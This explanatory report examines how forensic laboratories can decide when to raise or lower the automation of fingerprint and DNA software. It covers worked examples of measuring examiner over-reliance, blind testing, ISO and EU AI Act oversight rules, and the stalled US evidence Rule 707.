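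Judges disagreed about how much outside scrutiny forensic software needed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed STRmix evidence, although only two of the 50 studies presented to it were independent of the program's developers. The same year, a New Jersey court ordered that a defendant be given access to the source code of a rival program, TrueAllele. New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele in 2022 without requiring that the code be disclosed, and one of its judges objected that the human was an analyst "in name only".

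### Did experience come before reliance?

At the Army laboratory, practitioners gained experience with the algorithm before they relied on it, but the DNA laboratory's work required analysts to rely on it from the start. A Level 1 pilot makes little sense for a DNA mixture that analysts can't interpret alone. They could practise on samples of known origin, but not by comparing the output with their own opinion of a difficult case.

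The six levels also fit DNA work awkwardly because analysts use the same program in different ways. With a simple mixture, an analyst may see the answer before using STRmix to support it, roughly as at Level 2. With a complex mixture, the analyst's role is closer to overseeing the software, as at Level 4, even if the analyst still calls it just a tool. The choice of level also affects what happens when the software fails. The Army laboratory could withdraw FRStat and report its examiners' opinions, but a DNA laboratory that lost its software would have to call many mixtures inconclusive.

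Trust did not clearly follow the evidence of validity in either case. The Army's examiners had seen validation results, but they mainly doubted the ratios because they seemed too low compared with their own certainty about the match. Neumann's evidence suggested that some ratios were too high, and casework could hardly correct the examiners' impression. The examiners grew comfortable with FRStat and then defended it while statisticians were still disputing what its number meant.

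The Army's experience cannot show that a gradual introduction works better than a sudden one. The Army combined workshops, a pilot, managers' support and career opportunities. To separate their effects, researchers would need other laboratories to adopt FRStat with less preparation or start at a different level of automation, and to test all the examiners on prints of known origin. More than 80 organisations received the software, but none used it in casework, so there is no second laboratory to compare. Most of the account of the Army's experience also comes from Swofford, who ran the unit.

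## How should a laboratory decide when to raise or lower the level of automation?

The Army laboratory took nearly three months to move FRStat from Level 1 to Level 2, but other managers cannot tell from its experience when their own examiners are ready. A manager could base the decision on examiners' trust, test results or the stakes, or could set a fixed limit on what software may do. Each approach leaves something out, and a laboratory can measure much of what is missing.

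### Four rules for choosing a level

The practical reason to rely on experience is that examiners who have used a tool for some time mark minutiae more precisely and know which images it can't process. Swofford and Champod quote Grove and Meehl, who called clinical experience "an invaluable source of ideas" and the only way to acquire certain skills. Grove and Meehl added that experience can't settle disputes between practitioners, because each side appeals to its own experience. They were criticising clinicians who resisted formulas, but the objection also applies to examiners who trust a tool. If half of a laboratory's examiners trust it and half don't, more casework won't show which half is right.

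In its 2016 report on forensic evidence, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, judged methods by their test results. PCAST preferred objective methods, meaning procedures so fully specified that "either an automated system or human examiners exercising little or no judgment" could carry them out, because these should be more repeatable and less open to bias. It also said that experience was no substitute for evidence that a method works. By this reasoning, examiners' discomfort with a tool that outperforms them in testing is a poor reason to delay adopting it.

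Swofford and Champod interpret this as a call for complete automation, and consider it irresponsible to automate completely without a plan. But the council's definition doesn't require complete automation, because people following a fully specified procedure would also satisfy it. The bigger problem with basing the decision on the tool's performance is that validating software doesn't show how accurate an examiner will be when using it. In the face-matching experiments, people using a 95 percent accurate algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone. At Levels 2 and 3, the laboratory needs to know how accurate the examiner and the tool are together.

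A laboratory could also set the level according to the type of evidence and the consequences of a mistake. It might compare two clear, deliberately taken prints at Level 5 and a smudged latent print at Level 2. The legal risk depends on the level too. Swofford and Champod expect an examiner's opinion to remain admissible at Level 2 even if a judge excludes the algorithm. At Level 4, excluding the algorithm would probably affect the whole conclusion, and at Level 5 it almost certainly would.

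Matching the level of automation to the risk is sensible, but it is guesswork without error rates for each kind of evidence. It can also lead a laboratory to keep software out of its most serious cases because they feel too important to automate. If the software is more accurate on the prints in those cases, excluding it makes mistakes more likely where they do the most harm.

Finally, a laboratory could insist that a human always makes the decision. The Forensic Science Regulator's *FQSSG Fingerprint Interpretation Workshop Summary* records a 2021 talk in which Caroline Gibb argued that examiners would stay motivated if they saw that computers were there to inform their judgments and not to replace them. Two stronger reasons are that a person may notice when a print is unlike anything in the tool's test data, and that a lawyer can cross-examine a person. But an examiner who approves every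 output also meets this requirement, so the requirement alone doesn't ensure that the human contributes anything.

American fingerprint specialists have not imposed such a limit. At the same workshop, Henry Swofford described a 2018 decision by the fingerprint subcommittee of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, a standards body that NIST administers. The subcommittee recognised conclusions from an expert alone, from an expert supported by a statistical model, and from a model alone, without preferring any of them.

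A laboratory can combine these rules. It can use validation results to set the highest level of automation it would consider for each kind of print, then choose a lower level if a mistake would be especially harmful or hard to detect. Before raising the level, it can test whether its examiners improve on the tool's results or merely defer to them.

### Turning trust into a measurement

A laboratory can make trust a measurable condition by checking whether examiners know how reliable the tool is and whether they act on that knowledge. A questionnaire is enough to check what they know. Examiners estimate how often the tool is right on clear prints and on smudged ones, and the laboratory compares these estimates with the validation results.

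Because people don't always act on their stated trust, the laboratory also needs to watch them use the tool. Suppose the laboratory prepares 400 trials with known answers. In each, the examiner answers "same finger" or "different fingers", sees the tool's answer and then gives a final answer. The results below are invented.

| | Trials | Examiner right alone | Examiner right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
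| **Tool right** | 380 | 345 | 373 |
| **Tool wrong** | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| **Total** | 400 | 360 (90%) | 382 (95.5%) |

A manager who looked only at the bottom row would be pleased. The tool raised the examiner's accuracy from 90 to 95.5 percent, which is slightly better than the tool's own 95 percent. The other rows reveal the examiner's over-reliance and under-reliance:

over-reliance = correct opinions lost to wrong advice / correct opinions before wrong advice = 6 / 15 = 40%

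under-reliance = mistakes kept despite right advice / mistakes before right advice = 7 / 35 = 20%

These calculations assume that nobody corrected a mistake after wrong advice or abandoned a correct opinion after right advice. The totals don't show whether this is true, so the laboratory should keep the answers given before and after the advice in every trial.

On 395 of the 400 trials, at least one of the examiner's first answer and the tool's answer was right. The examiner's final answer was right on 382, with 6 of the other 13 lost to over-reliance on the tool and 7 to under-reliance. Compared with using the tool alone, the examiner corrected 9 wrong answers and replaced 7 right ones with wrong ones. A net gain of two could easily be luck, so this test gives little reason to believe that adding the examiner improves on the tool's accuracy.

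Whether 40 percent over-reliance is tolerable depends on the kind of mistake. With the tool's help, the examiner corrected 28 mistakes and gave up 6 correct opinions. If the 28 were missed matches and the 6 became false identifications, the tool would do more harm than good for any laboratory that considers a false identification more than 4.7 times as bad as a missed match (28/6). If the 28 were false identifications and the 6 became missed matches, the tool would be more valuable than its effect on overall accuracy suggests.

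The two rates are also imprecise. With only 15 relevant trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for over-reliance runs from about 16 to 68 percent, and the interval for under-reliance runs from about 8 to 37 percent. A laboratory that wanted to see 100 errors from a tool this accurate would need about 2,000 trials. It could save time by including more pairs that the tool gets wrong, but examiners who keep seeing errors may become more watchful than they are in casework, where errors are rare, so the test could underestimate over-reliance there.

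The test should follow the order of work at the level the laboratory is considering. In this example the examiner answers before seeing the tool's answer, as at Level 2, so the results don't show what would happen at Level 3. To test Level 3, half of the examiners could see the tool's answer first while the other half compare the same pairs without it. The groups could then swap roles for a new set of pairs. The laboratory would no longer see individual opinions change, but it could compare accuracy with and without the tool on the pairs the tool gets wrong.

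The laboratory should decide what counts as passing before it sees any results. For Level 3, it might require that examiners using the tool do at least as well as either the examiners or the tool alone on each type of print, and that over-reliance stay below a stated limit. No research establishes what that limit should be, but writing the standard down in advance at least stops managers from adjusting it to suit a tool they have already bought.

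### What the test should contain

Robson and colleagues recommend an equal number of same-source and different-source pairs, and their own experiment shows why. They tested the 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 untrained people of similar age, gender and education. The novices recognised 70 percent of pairs from the same finger, compared with 77 percent for the examiners. But they also judged 52 percent of pairs from different fingers to be the same, compared with 12 percent for the examiners. If most of the pairs had matched, the examiners would have scored only a little better than the novices.

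They also advise researchers to record inconclusive answers separately, because a tool could otherwise appear to reduce mistakes by making examiners more reluctant to reach a conclusion. A comparison group working without the tool would help a laboratory separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice. Each examiner should also get a random or balanced selection of pairs, so that nobody looks incompetent because they were given the hardest ones.

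A laboratory also needs to separate its results by print quality. Suppose 300 of the 400 prints in the worked example were clear and 100 were smudged, with the following results.

| Right answers | Tool alone | Examiner alone | Examiner with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300 clear prints** | 296 | 274 | 298 |
| **100 smudged prints** | 84 | 86 | 84 |

All of the improvement came from the clear prints. On smudged prints, the examiner did slightly worse with the tool than without it. A difference of two is too small to prove that the tool does harm, but it doesn't justify giving the tool more influence. This laboratory could reasonably try Level 3 for clear prints while keeping smudged ones at Level 2 and running more trials on them.

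At the regulator's workshop, Glenn Langenburg described a demanding way for users to test Xena, a model from the University of Lausanne that turns AFIS scores into likelihood ratios. The testers paired each latent print with a print from the same finger and with a close look-alike, which they found by searching a database that held no prints from the person who left the latent print. They counted how often the model produced misleading evidence, meaning a likelihood ratio below 1 for a true match or above 1 for a look-alike. They ran these tests with 4 to 13 minutiae marked.

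This design is strong because look-alikes are also the pairs most likely to fool an examiner. Langenburg also planned to have several people use the model on the same print, since its output depends heavily on how the user marks the minutiae. A laboratory considering Level 4 would especially need those results. If one examiner's marks produce a ratio of 4 and another's produce 400, the conclusion still depends on human judgment, even though neither examiner has given an opinion.

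### Blind cases

In a blind test, the laboratory's quality staff disguise a case whose answer they already know as ordinary work, so that examiners take no more care than usual. *Long-Term Vision and Strategic Priorities for Forensic Science in the United States* (Swofford, 2024) summarises the views of about 50 forensic and legal specialists whom NIST brought together in September 2023. They valued blind testing because it checks the whole process, from the submission of evidence to the final report.

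The Houston Forensic Science Center has tested its own examiners with blind cases for years. In 2021 Gardner, Neuman and Kelley reported the results for 376 latent prints, submitted in 144 such cases over about two and a half years. The examiners made no false identifications, though they did make other errors. When the person who had left the print was in the AFIS database, only about 42 percent of searches returned a list that included them. A test that gives examiners ready-made pairs of prints could not have revealed this, because it leaves out the database search. Quality scores from LQMetric were also related to the examiners' accuracy, which supports reporting results by print quality.

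A laboratory could measure reliance by including some blind cases in which it knows the tool gives the wrong answer. Suppose it handles 3,000 comparisons a year and makes one in 50 a blind test. If 20 of those 60 cases contain a wrong output, a year of testing will provide as many tool errors as the worked example. These errors would be more informative, because the examiners would have met them without knowing they were being tested. However, staff would have to create believable evidence and paperwork, and make sure that no fictional result ends up in a police file.

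### First opinions and written conflict rules

A laboratory can also collect evidence in real cases if the software hides its output until the examiner has entered an opinion, and then keeps that opinion unchanged in the file. Level 3 produces no such record, but a laboratory at that level could handle a random one in ten cases as it would at Level 2. That would give it a continuing sample of independent opinions and let examiners practise working unaided.

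It also needs written rules for disagreements, and the worked example shows how to compare them. The examiner's first answer conflicted with the tool's on 50 trials, of which the tool was right on 35 and the examiner on 15. They were both right on another 345. The possible rules give these results:

- Always keeping the examiner's answer gives 360 right answers.
- Always adopting the tool's answer gives 380.
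- Letting the examiner reconsider gives 382.
- Sending every conflict to a second examiner gives more than 382 only if that person resolves at least 38 of the 50 correctly.

The second examiner should not know which answer came from the software, or they may defer to it. In the other five trials, the examiner and the tool gave the same wrong answer, so a rule for resolving disagreements would not help. If false identifications are the main concern, the laboratory can use a one-sided rule like the Army's, which could only block associations.

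### When to move down a level

Swofford and Champod want a laboratory's monitoring to lead to corrective action, but they don't specify when that should include lowering the level of automation. A laboratory should be quicker to lower the level than to raise it. If it lowers the level unnecessarily, it can usually restore it after a few tests, whereas failing to lower it when needed may affect many cases before anyone notices. The laboratory can list in advance what would trigger a reduction.

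A software update may change the tool's errors even if the screen looks the same. The laboratory should go back to Level 2, or to Level 1 if the change is large, until the new version has passed the same known-answer tests. A new scanner or image format calls for similar caution because it changes the software's input.

A laboratory should lower the level of automation for evidence that its algorithm doesn't cover. Langenburg pointed out that Xena covers only the areas of a finger that appear on a standard fingerprint card, not fingertips, finger joints, palms or feet. Long experience with Xena on fingers is irrelevant to a palm print, so the laboratory should handle that print at Level 0. The rest of its casework can stay at its current level.

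If examiners and the tool normally disagree on 12.5 percent of comparisons, a laboratory should expect about 25 disagreements in the next 200. Chance alone would produce 35 or more in only about one in 40 such batches, so reaching 35 should prompt an investigation, though the cause may be harmless, such as a run of poor-quality prints. A sudden fall in disagreements also needs investigating, because it may mean that examiners have stopped forming their own opinions.

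One missed error in the tool's output during a blind test does not prove that examiners rely on the tool too much. A false identification that neither the tool nor the examiner caught is more serious, and the laboratory should suspend the higher level of automation for similar prints until it understands what happened.

Staff changes call for a narrower response. A new examiner can work at Level 2 until they pass the reliance test, while their colleagues continue at Level 3. This answers a question that Swofford and Champod leave open, and it follows if readiness depends on a test rather than on the laboratory's collective experience.

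Lowering the level of automation is safe only if examiners can still do the work themselves, so a fingerprint laboratory at Level 4 should regularly test its examiners without the tool.

### What standards and regulators require

None of the main standards and laws makes a higher level of automation conditional on experience with the tool. The closest is the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires a laboratory to document each role's requirements, including education, training, skills and experience, and to authorise staff for particular tasks. A laboratory could add Swofford and Champod's condition to those requirements, but the standard doesn't oblige it to. The standard does require laboratories to validate software changes before using them and to revalidate a method if a change affects the original validation, which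 supports treating an update as a trigger for reviewing the level of automation.

ISO 21043, a newer standard written specifically for forensic science, describes how forensic work should proceed from the crime scene to the report. Its parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting came out in 2025. The standard doesn't set levels of automation.

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. It requires the organisations it covers to validate their methods for the intended use and show that their staff are competent. This is closer to PCAST's approach than to the experience-based rule, although competence includes some practice.

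The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able, among other things, to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement is welcome but weak, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. A laboratory that measured over-reliance would have much better evidence that its oversight worked.

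For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from surveillance footage, Article 14 also requires at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes an exception for law enforcement where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. Police laboratories may therefore be exempt, even though a false match in their work could lead to an arrest. Two people who have seen the tool's answer may share a bias, so the second check is worth more if that person works without seeing it.

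These duties do not yet apply to the systems in question. Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the high-risk obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. That list includes some AI systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Whether it covers a particular fingerprint tool depends on how the tool works and what the laboratory uses it for. If it does, Level 5 would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because nobody could override the output.

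### What American courts require

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in American federal courts, experience can help qualify a person as an expert, but the expert's methods must also be reliable. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an article abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that experts already have to demonstrate the reliability of any AI tools they rely on. An examiner who testifies about a conclusion reached at Levels 2 to 4 should therefore expect questions about the tool's error rate, however long they have used it.

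The gap that Bellin identifies concerns witnesses who are not experts. For example, no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that a chatbot named the defendant as the culprit. Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. In a forensic laboratory, the proposed rule would matter mostly at Level 5, or if the person presenting a result had only operated the software.

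According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee reviewed mixed public comments on the proposed rule in May 2026 and decided not to move it forward. Some commentators saw no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The commentators also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the output or good validation tests could be enough.

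The committee's compromise redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. Evidence from a system that nobody can explain could still be admissible if an expert described the system's training and showed that it rarely errs.

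These questions are useful to a laboratory even if the rule never takes effect. They concern the tool's performance on comparable evidence, and a laboratory cannot answer any of them by citing the operator's years of use. The note also repeats earlier guidance on Rule 702 that a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain why that experience is a sufficient basis for the opinion. An examiner who has never learned which of a tool's outputs were wrong would struggle to give that explanation.

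Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, an analysis from May 2026, put the earliest possible date for any version of the rule more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin instead proposes extending the ban on hearsay to statements by AI. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.
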